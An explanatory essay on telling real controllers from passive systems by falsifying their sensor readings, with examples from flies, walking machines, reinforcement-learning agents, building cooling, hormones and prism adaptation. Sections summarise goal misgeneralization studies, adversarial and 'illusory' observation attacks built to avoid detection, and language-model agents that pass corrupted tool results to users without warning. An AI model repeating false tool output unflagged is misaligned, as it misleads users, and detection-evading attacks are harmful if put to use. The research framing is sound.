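The experiment grew out of a puzzle about voluntary movement. Powers (2022), in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, recalls that physiologists thought postural reflexes corrected any deviation from a normal posture. If a fly's visual loop cancels every rotation, it should also cancel the fly's own turns, yet a fly in a motionless cylinder turns without difficulty. The fly was not blind while turning, because having its head upside down made it circle.

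Von Holst and Mittelstaedt at first proposed that the nervous system compares what the fly sees with either a copy of its motor command (an *efference copy*) or signals from the moving parts of its body. A year later, Mittelstaedt pointed out that neither was necessary, because the fly could add a turning command to the visual loop. With a loop gain of 9, a command that would turn a fly at 100 degrees per second in darkness would turn it at 10 in a lit, motionless cylinder. The loop slows the turn but doesn't prevent it, so a larger command can still turn the fly as fast as it needs.

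Heisenberg and Wolf studied the same question in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a device that measured its turning force and used the signal to rotate the surrounding view, so the fly controlled what it saw while its body stayed still. The flies kept the view steady, but now and then produced a half-second burst of force that turned the view by roughly 30 degrees. During a burst, a fly did not react to the visual movement that its own turn would cause, but it reacted quickly and strongly if the experimenters moved the view the opposite way.

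Heisenberg and Wolf attribute this to an efference copy that suppresses the response in one direction only. So fruit flies seem to use such a copy, although Mittelstaedt showed that a fly could turn without one. A false reading given during a burst in the suppressed direction would have little effect, even though the fly normally acts on what it sees.

### Walking machines with no reading to falsify

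A steady gait can also arise without feedback from sensors. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine with stiff legs, a hinge at the hip and curved feet. Gravity and the legs' inertia produced its gait without active control. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk suited to the slope. On a 2.5 per cent slope, it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

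He explains the recovery with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its spokes. The wheel gains the same amount of energy from the slope on every step, and loses a fixed fraction of its kinetic energy when the next spoke hits the ground. Suppose it gains 3 units and then loses 30 per cent. It has a steady cycle at 7 units, since adding 3 makes 10, and 70 per cent of 10 is 7. If a push raises its energy to 17, the next steps bring it down to 14, then 11.9, and back towards 7. A faster wheel loses more energy on each impact, just as a fuller bathtub loses water faster through its drain.

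For the walking machine on the 2.5 per cent slope, McGeer calculates that a small deviation in speed shrinks to about 70 per cent of its size with each step. After ten steps, or a little over six seconds, less than 3 per cent of it remains. But he calculates that the walk is unstable on slopes below 0.8 per cent.

The walking machine settles into a repeating cycle, so its resting value is its speed at the same point in each step. Changing the slope changes that speed, just as tilting the bowl moves the marble, but attaching a faulty speedometer would not change how the machine walks.

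McGeer contrasts his machine with a biped that Mita and colleagues built in 1984. The biped's controller compares the joint angles with commanded angles and tries to remove the difference by the end of each step. If one of the joint sensors read five degrees too high, the controller would bring that joint to rest about five degrees too low.

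## Edited observations in reinforcement learning agents

The engineers who built the 1984 biped chose its commanded joint angles, so they knew what its controller was correcting towards. Nobody writes such a value into an agent that learns by *reinforcement learning*. Training starts with a neural network that acts almost at random, and adjusts it to make actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a function that takes an observation and gives a probability for each available action. The designers know what they rewarded, but they have to find out by experiment what the trained policy steers towards.

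*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy that moves a mouse through mazes containing cheese. At each step, the policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. A program carries out the chosen move and draws a new image, which closes the feedback loop. The reward shaped the network during training but is not an input, so the image is the policy's only sensor reading.

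An experimenter can intervene in this loop in four ways. Observation edits falsify only the picture, while environment edits change the maze itself. *Activation edits* change some of the numbers that the network computes as it turns the picture into an action. Some agents also receive an instruction, such as which object to fetch, and the experimenter can change it without changing the maze or the picture.

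Changing the instruction alters the agent's reference value rather than its sensor reading, just as turning a thermostat's dial changes its set temperature. In both cases, the experimenter can't always tell from where the system settles which of the two has changed, so they have to know what the edited input represents.

### Cheese in a corridor

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered from 0 to 20, with cheese at cell 12. It receives two numbers, its own position and the cheese's. It steps right if its own number is smaller, steps left if its own number is larger, and stays put if they match. Let x be the agent's true position, b an offset added to its position reading, c the cheese's true position and e an offset added to the cheese's displayed position. The agent stops where x + b = c + e, so

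x* = c + e − b

If the cheese is at cell 12 but the experimenter draws it at cell 15, e equals 3 and the agent stops at 15. If the experimenter instead adds 3 to the agent's reading of its own position, the agent stops at 9, where the reading is 12. With both edits, the errors cancel and the agent stops at 12. Similarly, the ants that walked both ways on stilts searched near the right place.

If the agent is only a cart on a floor that slopes down from both ends to a drain at cell 12, it rolls to 12 whatever its display shows. An agent that always moves right also ignores both edits and ends up against the wall at cell 20. If someone moves it back to cell 5, it returns to 20, so an experimenter who only moved it could wrongly conclude that it controls its position.

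A fourth possibility is a policy that learned to go to cell 12 because the cheese was always there in training. It uses the agent's position but not the cheese's. The table gives the cell where each system stops.

| What moves the agent | No edit | Cheese drawn at 15 | Own position reads 3 too high | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking policy | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Policy that goes to cell 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
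| Floor sloping to a drain at 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Policy that always moves right | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Editing the environment can be less informative than editing the agent's observation. If the cheese lies in the drain and the experimenter moves both to cell 15, the cart rolls to 15 and the cheese-seeking agent walks there, so their destinations don't distinguish passive convergence from control.

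Many training environments end the episode when the agent touches its target, which can spoil the test. Suppose a cheese-seeking agent starts at cell 0, and its observation is edited to show the cheese at cell 15 when the real cheese is at 12. The agent would run into the real cheese on its way to 15 and be recorded as finishing at 12. Switching the rule off avoids this, as does starting the agent at cell 20 so that it reaches 15 first.

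Falsifying the agent's own position is harder in a maze than in a corridor. If the experimenter draws the mouse three squares to the right of its true position, the picture may show it inside a wall. Training never included such a picture, so the agent's next moves may have little to do with its usual goal.

### A coin that the agent ignores

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

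Moving the coin was an environment edit, but in this game it is almost as informative as an observation edit. The coin exerts no force on the agent, and the policy has no memory of earlier pictures. Until the agent touches the coin, moving it and only drawing it elsewhere produce the same pictures and therefore the same action probabilities. An agent that used the coin's position to steer would have approached it in both cases.

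An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, and found that their agents collected the visible coin somewhat more often. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so the difference could just mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

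The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. The wall had therefore been stopping the agent as it would stop a rolling ball, and the agent had not been correcting its position to stay there.

The researchers also examined the *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. On 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimate peaked just before the agent reached the permeable wall, but the agent passed through and kept going. An experimenter who edited images and watched only the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would stop.

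The remedy was to vary the coin's position in training so that it was not always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and trained another agent with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. That agent did well wherever the coin was placed.

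### Colour, shape and an invisible object

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This suggests it was looking for yellow rather than a line, but a later study found a more complicated explanation.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that objects sometimes disappeared from the images the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives it at 64 by 64. Shrinking the image made the lines disappear about half of the time and the gems about a fifth of the time, so the original agent may sometimes have been choosing between a gem and an empty maze. They redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow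 gem to the red line.

They also measured how often an agent steps on one object on its way to another. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference for it. The invisible object is an observation edit, because the picture leaves out something the maze contains. The swaps of lines and gems were environment edits, because the new objects were in the maze.

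The researchers then trained 100 agents the same way, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

The favoured explanation is based on how the picture stores colour. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. A policy can find a yellow line using either value, but it will also go for a green line only if it relies on the green value. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, though the first preference accounted for only about 56 per cent of the variation between agents in the second.

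An experimenter who wants to falsify "yellowness" has to find out which pixel values the policy uses. These may differ between two agents with identical training. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In ordinary games of Pong, it is hard to tell whether an agent is following the ball or its opponent's paddle, because the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent.

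Some of the agents chose actions using a decision tree that people can read. In one example, the tree compared how high the two paddles were and largely ignored the ball. To test whether agents relied on the opponent's paddle, the researchers made it invisible while it kept playing, which blocked a reading without changing the game. The scores of these agents and of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play.

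The agents, or at least those with readable rules, probably played worse with the opponent's paddle hidden because they relied on it, rather than because the picture looked unfamiliar. Agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained without information about the opponent could play both the normal game and the one with the hidden paddle. The decision tree also shows which heights it compares.

The group also tested an environment edit in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the edit. A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, while the ball is moving towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The agent receives an accurate picture of the stationary paddle, and it performs worse.

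Blüml and colleagues made more than 200 such changes to Atari games, most of which should make the games easier. They had people practise 15 of the games and then play a changed version of each, and scores rose on 13. IMPALA, the deep agent that kept the highest scores on the changed games, still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15. The human results make it unlikely that the changes simply made the games too hard.

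*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already described the weakness in Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball played no better than random when they faced a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time. The report suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

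A falling score shows that an agent relied on the paddle, but not where the agent moved in response to the false information. Shifting the displayed paddle would test a more exact prediction. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which found the same flaw, used a version of Pong that suits this test. Its agent receives six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the ball's two coordinates and two velocities. An experimenter could add 10 to only the opponent's paddle height. An agent that matches its opponent's height would hold its own paddle 10 units too high, while one that follows the ball would move as before.

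### Editing activations in the maze network

Mini and colleagues studied a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent behaved inconsistently. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. When it didn't, it often went towards the corner.

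Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. An experimenter who drew the cheese far from the agent might therefore see no effect, even though the agent does steer by nearer cheese.

About halfway through the network there are 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location. When they set a single number in one of these channels to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. The edit did not work everywhere, and its effect was weaker for targets far from the usual path to the top right-hand corner.

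They also replaced the values of all 11 channels with values that the network had computed for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in that maze was somewhere else, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The same-place replacement works like a sham, because it disturbs the network in the same way without giving a false location. That the move still changed in 11 per cent of those cases suggests that the channels carry other information too.

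To compare methods, Mini and colleagues calculated the typical per-step probability that the agent would take the direct path to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network therefore seems to represent the cheese elsewhere too, so the edits probably falsified only some of its internal readings, much as heating a dog's hypothalamus left its other temperature sensors unaffected.

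An activation edit can act as a false reading or as a new reference value, depending on what the edited activations represent. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the channels' values change with the cheese's position, as a sensor's output would. Editing them therefore resembles changing the agent's observation to show the cheese somewhere else.

Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers measured how the network's activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent moved. The agent often behaved as though the network had not detected any cheese. Adding the difference did not change how likely the agent was to head for the cheese. If the activations represented how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding the difference should have made this more likely.

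Activation edits can also change an agent's plan, which comes between the sensor reading and the action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers decoded an agent's planned route from its internal state. When they added the network's own pattern for "the agent will never step here" to chosen squares, the decoded route changed. This shows that the plan can change, but not whether the agent would correct its course after being moved.

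Some agents take their goal as a separate input. In XLand, a collection of simulated games from DeepMind, an experimenter can change the goal mid-episode without changing the world or the agent's view of it. If the agent then pursues the new goal, its behaviour depends on the goal input. The new goal might still only trigger a fixed sequence of moves, so the experimenter would also have to falsify the agent's view to test whether the agent uses what it observes to correct its position.

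### A trained cooling system with a faulty thermometer

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, trained a neural network agent to cool a simulated building in Californian summer weather. They rewarded it for keeping the temperature between 19 and 24 °C and energy costs low. They then replaced some of the thermometer's readings with random values between 10 and 40 °C, while the simulator tracked the true temperature.

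In a one-zone building, the rate at which the temperature strayed outside the comfort range rose from 0.08 per cent with accurate readings to 11.19 per cent when each reading had an 80 per cent chance of being false. In a four-zone building, the rates rose from 0–1.42 per cent to 36–60 per cent. Falsifying the readings did not directly heat or cool the rooms, so the false readings must have acted through the trained controller.

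A steady offset, unlike random readings, would make it possible to predict a particular new resting value. If the thermometer always read two degrees too high and the agent relied on it alone, the agent should keep the room between 17 and 22 °C. The actual shift could be smaller because the agent also receives the outdoor temperature, the strength of the sunshine and a weather forecast.

Xu and colleagues then added two more networks. One predicts the current temperature from earlier readings and cooling actions, and the other chooses between the prediction and the thermometer reading. With the same 80 per cent chance of a false reading in the one-zone building, the temperature left the comfort range at a rate of only 0.20 per cent. The system is a controller with a second source of information, but someone who judged it by this result alone could mistake it for a passive one.

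Sudden jumps between 10 and 40 °C are easy to detect in a room that warms slowly. A small steady offset should be harder to detect, because all the earlier readings contain the same error. An offset would therefore be a better test of this system and give a more exact prediction.

### Why adversarial observations are weak evidence

Security researchers also edit the observations of trained agents, usually to make them fail. In a common form of attack, the agent receives

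o = s + φ

where s is the true observation and φ is a change that the attacker chooses at each step. The attacker keeps φ within a size limit and picks whatever lowers the agent's reward most.

The formula resembles an offset, but a small φ need not represent any false state of the world. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and an attacker can change many of them slightly. A person may still see the cheese at cell 12 when the network's output switches from right to left. The change exploits the network's sensitivity to a particular pattern of pixels without depicting cheese at cell 15.

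An attacker might even be able to steer a policy that normally moves only right. If the policy is a neural network that takes images as input, some pattern of pixels may make it output "left". The attacker could then bring the agent to cell 15 and hold it there, although the policy had never steered towards anything.

In that case, the attacker is the controller. The attacker observes the agent's true position, compares it with 15 and chooses the next change to correct the difference. The agent only carries out the moves. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the rule for the edit in advance, such as "draw the cheese three cells to the right", and not adjusting it in response to what the agent does.

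Ordinary attacks on an agent's observations are detectable because they change the statistics of those observations. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attack can instead keep the sequence of observations close to what the agent would normally receive, so they appear to follow the environment's usual rules. In a small study, people also found these illusory attacks harder to notice.

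The simplest example has two starting states, A and B, which occur one third and two thirds of the time. The attacker always displays B when the true state is A, and displays A half the time when the true state is B. The display is wrong in two thirds of episodes, but the agent still observes A in one third and B in two thirds, so it cannot detect the attack from these frequencies.

This attack presents the agent with a specific false state, but it is designed to reduce the agent's reward, not to find out where the agent would settle. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show what the agent steers towards.

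The consistency requirement is still useful to an experimenter. In the corridor, adding 3 to the agent's position reading is mostly consistent, because each step still changes the reading by one. The agent would receive an impossible position, such as 22 in a corridor that ends at 20, only in the last three cells. Starting the agent at the left avoids this.

### False tool results for language-model agents

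A language model agent learns much of what it knows about its task from tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Several papers from 2026 edit the agent's observations by replacing a tool's result with a false one.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gives agents corrupted results from web searches, code and other language models. It measures the *override rate*, how often a false result changes an answer the agent gets right without the tool. Agents can question a result, and even mention the correct value, yet still present the false answer without warning the user. An experimenter therefore has to record what the agent finally does as well as whether it expresses doubt.

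*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) presents each task in two versions, one with accurate tool results and one with false ones. It excludes one system because the software altered the final answer only after the agent had finished. That edit changes the agent's output, not the tool results it receives, so it cannot show whether the agent uses those results.

In *When Tools Lie* (2026), a hidden program falsifies at most one tool result while an agent solves a mathematical problem. The analysis excludes 27 trials in which the program targeted a tool that the agent never used. The agent received no false result in those trials, so they aren't evidence of resistance, just as warming a thermometer that isn't connected to a thermostat doesn't show that the thermostat is passive.

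*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) corrupts between 30 and 70 per cent of the observations that question-answering agents receive. Instructing the agents to be sceptical raised their scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. A second method samples each observation twice and accepts it only if the two samples share enough words. This raised one model's scores by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered another's by 1.7 to 4.8.

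At 30 per cent corruption, the check accepted 527 of 1,043 observations, or 50.5 per cent. This is close to the 49 per cent expected if it accepted an observation only when both samples were accurate, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. The check works because the two samples go wrong independently. If a tool always added the same error, both samples would contain it and the check would accept them.

An agent may also fail to use an observation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines cases in which language-model agents in simulated environments neglected what they had observed. When the researchers added an accurate description of the environment's state to the agent's history, its measured beliefs became correct. An agent that neglects a true observation would probably neglect a false one in the same place, so editing that observation might have no effect even if the agent acts on others.

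The four studies of false tool results show that these results can change an agent's answers, but the studies do not test for control. The agent's answer does not affect the fact being reported by the tool, so the loop is open. A changed answer is closer to the motorized blind's response to a shaded sensor than to a thermostat's correction. Few studies of game-playing or language-model agents seem to edit only the agent's observations and then check where a variable it influences settles.

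A suitable task would give the agent something to regulate, such as a website's response time. Suppose a language-model agent adds and removes servers to keep that time at 200 milliseconds, based on readings from a monitoring tool. The experimenter makes the tool read 50 milliseconds too high and measures the true response time separately. If the agent uses the tool's readings to control the response time, it should add servers until the true time is about 150 milliseconds, then bring it back to about 150 after a surge in visitors.

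## Misleading results and unclear cases

Falsifying a sensor can have side effects that make a passive system look like a controller. Suppose the program that falsifies the website monitoring tool's reading runs on the website's own servers and slows them down. The true response time would then change even if nothing used the reading. A real controller can also fail to respond to a false reading, for several reasons.

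### Interventions that also push

A side effect is most misleading when it moves the variable in the same direction a controller would. A lamp beside a thermostat mostly avoids this problem. Heat escaping from the lamp warms the room, while a controller acting on the false reading cools it, so the escaped heat can shrink the shift but can't imitate it. The same is true of the probe that warmed the dogs' hypothalamus.

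Drugs that falsify a sensor's reading often affect other parts of the system too. Encaleret blocks the calcium-sensing receptor, which makes the parathyroid glands raise blood calcium, the opposite of cinacalcet's effect. But the kidneys have the same receptor, and blocking it there makes them return more calcium to the blood. Blood calcium could therefore rise on encaleret even if the glands did not respond.

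*PTH-Independent CaSR Inhibition with the Oral Calcilytic Encaleret Improves Calcium Homeostasis* (Hartley, Gafni and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of encaleret in ten people who had lost most or all of their parathyroid function after neck surgery. Within 48 hours, their average blood calcium rose from 8.5 to 9.2 milligrams per decilitre, and the calcium in their urine fell from 405 to 180 milligrams a day. Their parathyroid hormone rose briefly after the first dose, then returned to its old low level and stayed there. They were cutting down their calcium supplements at the time, so those can't explain the rise in blood calcium. The trial had no untreated group for comparison, but the drop in urine calcium was large and appeared on the first day.

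These patients serve the same purpose as a room with its heater disconnected. Given their results, a rise in calcium on encaleret does not prove that the parathyroid glands regulate calcium.

The kidneys' contribution may also come from a false reading. Normally, the kidneys excrete much more calcium once blood calcium passes a threshold. Hartley and colleagues recount a 1983 study in which excretion rose much less steeply with blood calcium in people who had lost parathyroid function and also carried an inactivating mutation in the receptor. *A novel mouse model for familial hypocalciuric hypercalcemia* explains that when blood calcium is high, the kidney's receptor reduces the proteins that let calcium pass back into the blood. The kidneys therefore seem to correct calcium using their own reading, which encaleret falsifies along with the glands'. This confounds a study of the glands, but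 it is part of the answer if the question is whether the body as a whole senses calcium.

An experimenter who can't remove the suspected controller can check its output instead. Suppose a cold draught removes 2 °C per hour from the heated room. The room settles at 18.8 °C instead of 19 °C, and the heater's output rises from 9 to 10.8 °C per hour. If a lamp makes the thermostat read 2 °C too high, the room also gets colder, but the heater's output falls to 7.2 °C per hour. The controller works against a shift caused by a push such as the draught, but it causes the shift itself when its reading is false. A drug that only made the kidneys retain calcium should lower parathyroid hormone in people with working glands, but drugs like encaleret raise it.

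### Responses without a loop

If someone covers the light sensor of a street lamp at noon, the lamp comes on and the street gets brighter. The street's brightness has followed a false reading, but the lamp does not regulate that brightness, because the sensor points at the sky and is shielded from the lamp's own light.

Two signs distinguish a street lamp with a covered light sensor from a controller. The sensor's reading stays dark after the street brightens, whereas a strong controller would bring its reading most of the way back to its earlier level. The street also brightens by the same amount however thick the cover is, as long as the lamp comes on, whereas a controller's shift grows with the error in its reading. The experimenter can confirm that there is no feedback loop by lighting the street with a floodlight that doesn't reach the sensor, which won't change the lamp's output.

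A mechanical example is harder to recognize. *The Origins of Feedback Control* (Mayr, 1970) describes a windmill that Edmund Lee patented in 1745. Its sails pivoted on their arms, and a counterweight held them tilted forward. When the wind overcame the counterweight, the sails tilted the other way and the mill slowed. Mayr does not count this as feedback control, because nothing in the mechanism senses the mill's speed.

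Lightening the counterweight on Lee's windmill would slow the mill in a strong wind, and an experimenter might think they had falsified its speed sensor. The control arm is to change the mill's speed without changing the wind, for example by moving the millstones apart so that they turn more easily. Lee's sails would hardly respond, because the wind would be no stronger. A design that Thomas Mead patented in 1787 would reduce the area of its sails as the mill sped up, because it measured the millstones' speed with a whirling pendulum.

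Lee's windmill had a real control loop, but it controlled the direction the mill faced. A small wheel at the back, the fantail, stood at right angles to the main wheel. Whenever the main wheel was not facing the wind, the wind spun the fantail, which turned the top of the mill through gears until the fantail was edge-on to the wind again. If someone mounted the fantail ten degrees askew, the mill would settle facing ten degrees away from the wind.

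### Controllers that barely move

A controller may respond weakly to a false reading because it has another sensor. Suppose the heated room has two thermometers, and the thermostat gives weight w to the one beside the lamp and 1 − w to the other. If the lamp raises its thermometer's reading by b, the combined reading is

w(x + b) + (1 − w)x = x + w·b

When two thermometers are weighted equally, a two-degree error in one shifts the combined reading by only one degree, so the room cools by 0.9 degrees instead of 1.8.

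An experimenter who didn't know about the other thermometer would find that the room followed 45 per cent of the offset, and would calculate a loop gain of about 0.8, when the real gain is 9. The table compares this room with three others that each have only one sensor. As before, a is the strength of the leak and k is the heater's response, both per hour. The entries are changes in the resting temperature, in °C.

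| Room | One sensor reads 2 °C too high | All sensors read 2 °C too high | Push of 2 °C per hour | Same push, heater output fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor (a = 1, k = 9) | −1.8 | −1.8 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Two sensors (a = 1, k = 9) | −0.9 | −1.8 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Weak heater (a = 1, k = 0.82) | −0.9 | −0.9 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Thin walls (a = 5.5, k = 4.5) | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Pushing the room's temperature rules out the weak heater but not the thin walls, which resist the push passively. Fixing the heater's output and pushing again distinguishes the thin-walled room from the room with two thermometers. The experimenter doesn't need to find the second thermometer for this test, but if they do find it, falsifying both at once should double the shift.

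In a system with several sensors, a single false reading can also have no effect. If a thermostat has three accurate thermometers and uses the middle value, an offset on one of them does not change the room's temperature. The same offset on two of them changes it by the full 1.8 degrees. Blocking one sensor at a time would also fail to reveal the control, because the other two would maintain the temperature. The experimenter has to falsify sensors in combination and in the same direction.

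Some controllers reject implausible readings. Suppose a thermostat switches to a backup thermometer whenever the main one jumps by more than five degrees in a minute. A sudden offset of two degrees moves the room by 1.8 degrees, while a sudden offset of ten degrees has no lasting effect. If the experimenter introduced the ten-degree offset gradually over an hour, the thermostat would accept the readings and the room would cool by nine degrees.

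People may discount large errors gradually. *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation* proposes that people misjudge the position of their hand after an experimental perturbation, and that each increase in the perturbation adds less to the misjudgement. The effect of a single perturbation becomes negligible within three trials. An experimenter who sees no response to a large perturbation should therefore try a smaller one, or measure sooner, before concluding that the system is passive.

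A control system can look passive when its actuator is at its limit. Powers notes that if cancelling a disturbance takes more output than a system can produce, the output stays at its maximum and control is lost. Suppose it is −5 °C outdoors and a room's heater can supply at most 12 degrees per hour. The room settles at 7 °C with the heater at full power. A lamp that raises the thermostat's reading by two degrees changes nothing, because the thermostat is still calling for far more heat than the heater can supply. The lamp would have to add nearly 12 degrees before the heater turned down. The heater doesn't counteract small disturbances to the room's temperature either, so every test would make the room look passive. Running the tests on a milder day avoids the problem.

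Low loop gain also produces a small shift, but a slow or noisy controller can appear to have low gain when its gain is high. Powers gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*. In a model of its behaviour, the response cancels the average effect of a disturbance perfectly, which implies a high gain, but it is very noisy and can't keep up with rapid disturbances. A short test on such a system could easily miss a shift that averaging many long runs would reveal.

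### Recalibration and the after-effect

People can learn to correct the false reading they get when they look through prisms. In *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation* (Spang, Wischhusen and Fahle, 2017), people threw softballs at a spot on a wall two metres away while wearing prisms that shifted their view by about 16 degrees. The first throw missed by an average of 14.0 degrees when the prisms shifted the view to the right and 12.7 degrees when they shifted it to the left. The average miss fell to about one degree after 120 throws and about 0.6 degrees after 240. Someone who measured only the last throws would conclude that the prisms had almost no effect.

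The throwers could learn because they could still see roughly how far each throw missed. The ball stuck to the wall where it landed, and the prisms shifted the images of the ball and the target equally. If the experimenters had also shown a false landing point, the throwers would presumably have learned to throw to the wrong place.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Human Cerebellum-Dependent Motor Learning through Prism Adaptation* (Hashimoto, Honda and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly people recalibrate. Participants reached for a target on a touchscreen while wearing a prism that shifted their view by 25 degrees. Goggles blocked their view during each reach, then let them see for a tenth of a second where their finger had landed. In healthy people under 70, the median time constant was five trials, the time it takes for about 63 per cent of the removable error to disappear. If the error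 decayed to zero at this rate, its average over all 100 trials would be only about 6 per cent of the first error, so the experimenter has to analyse the first few trials separately.

The other evidence comes from removing the prisms. In the experiment by Spang and colleagues, the first throw without prisms missed by 10 or 11 degrees in the opposite direction. This *after-effect* distinguishes recalibration from the other reasons for a missing shift. If the system were passive, the sensor irrelevant or the signal rejected, the system would not have adjusted to the false reading, so ending that reading would cause no after-effect.

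A thermostat with an accurate second thermometer could show the same pattern. It could gradually learn to subtract the lamp's two degrees from its main reading, and the room would return to 19 °C. If someone then removed the lamp, the thermostat would keep subtracting two degrees from a reading that was now correct, and the room would warm to 20.8 °C until the thermostat relearned.

People can also compensate for prisms deliberately. Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea (2018), in *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation*, explain how this differs from realignment, using the example of a rifle whose telescopic sight is misaligned by ten degrees. The shooter can aim ten degrees to the other side of the target or realign the sight. On the traditional account, people re-aim quickly at first, while a slower realignment causes most of the after-effect. *Facilitatory Effects of Leftward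 Prism Adaptation on Verbal Fluency in Japanese Speakers* likewise treats the after-effect as more than strategy alone can explain. The after-effect in the throwing experiment was smaller than the error people had removed, perhaps because part of their correction was deliberate and they dropped it once the prisms were off.

Experimenters usually measure the after-effect by asking people to point without seeing where their hand lands, because visible misses would start a new round of learning. Two other tests show where the change occurred. Pointing straight ahead while blindfolded measures the change in the felt direction of the arm, and reporting when a moving light is straight ahead measures the change in vision. Petitet and colleagues report that in several studies the two changes added up to the whole after-effect.

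The first error people make after putting on prisms is usually smaller than the optical shift. In a pointing task, Spang and colleagues found that it was 66 per cent as large. *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation* reports that people's sense of where their head is pointing changes as soon as they put on the prisms, before they have seen themselves miss. An experimenter who calculated a loop gain from the 66 per cent would be treating this immediate correction as weak control.

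Hashimoto and colleagues found that people with diseases of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in motor learning, adapted slowly and incompletely to a prism. One 63-year-old man consistently missed far to the right with the prism on, a lasting error that most people learn to correct.

### Devices that sense and act with the same parts

Some devices have no separate sensor to falsify. For these, an experimenter can instead check whether any part can take a value that doesn't match the physical variable and still drive the correction.

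In the Watt governor, a belt or gears from the engine's shaft spin the weighted arms, which work the steam valve through a linkage. According to the lecture slides *Feedback Control*, the device "combines sensing, actuation, and control". But the height of the weights carries information about speed. Ignoring the weight of the arms and the linkage, the weights settle at a distance below the pivot of

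h = g/ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute, this is about 25 centimetres, and at 66 turns it is about 20.5.

Fitting a different pulley changes how fast the arms spin relative to the engine. If they spin ten per cent faster than before at the same engine speed, they close the valve further, and the engine settles nearly nine per cent below its old speed. If the belt comes off, the weights drop and the valve opens fully, as it would if the reading were clamped at zero. The governor is therefore a controller with a reading, although it has no separate comparator. The lengths of the linkage determine the valve opening for each arm position, so adjusting them is like turning a thermostat's dial.

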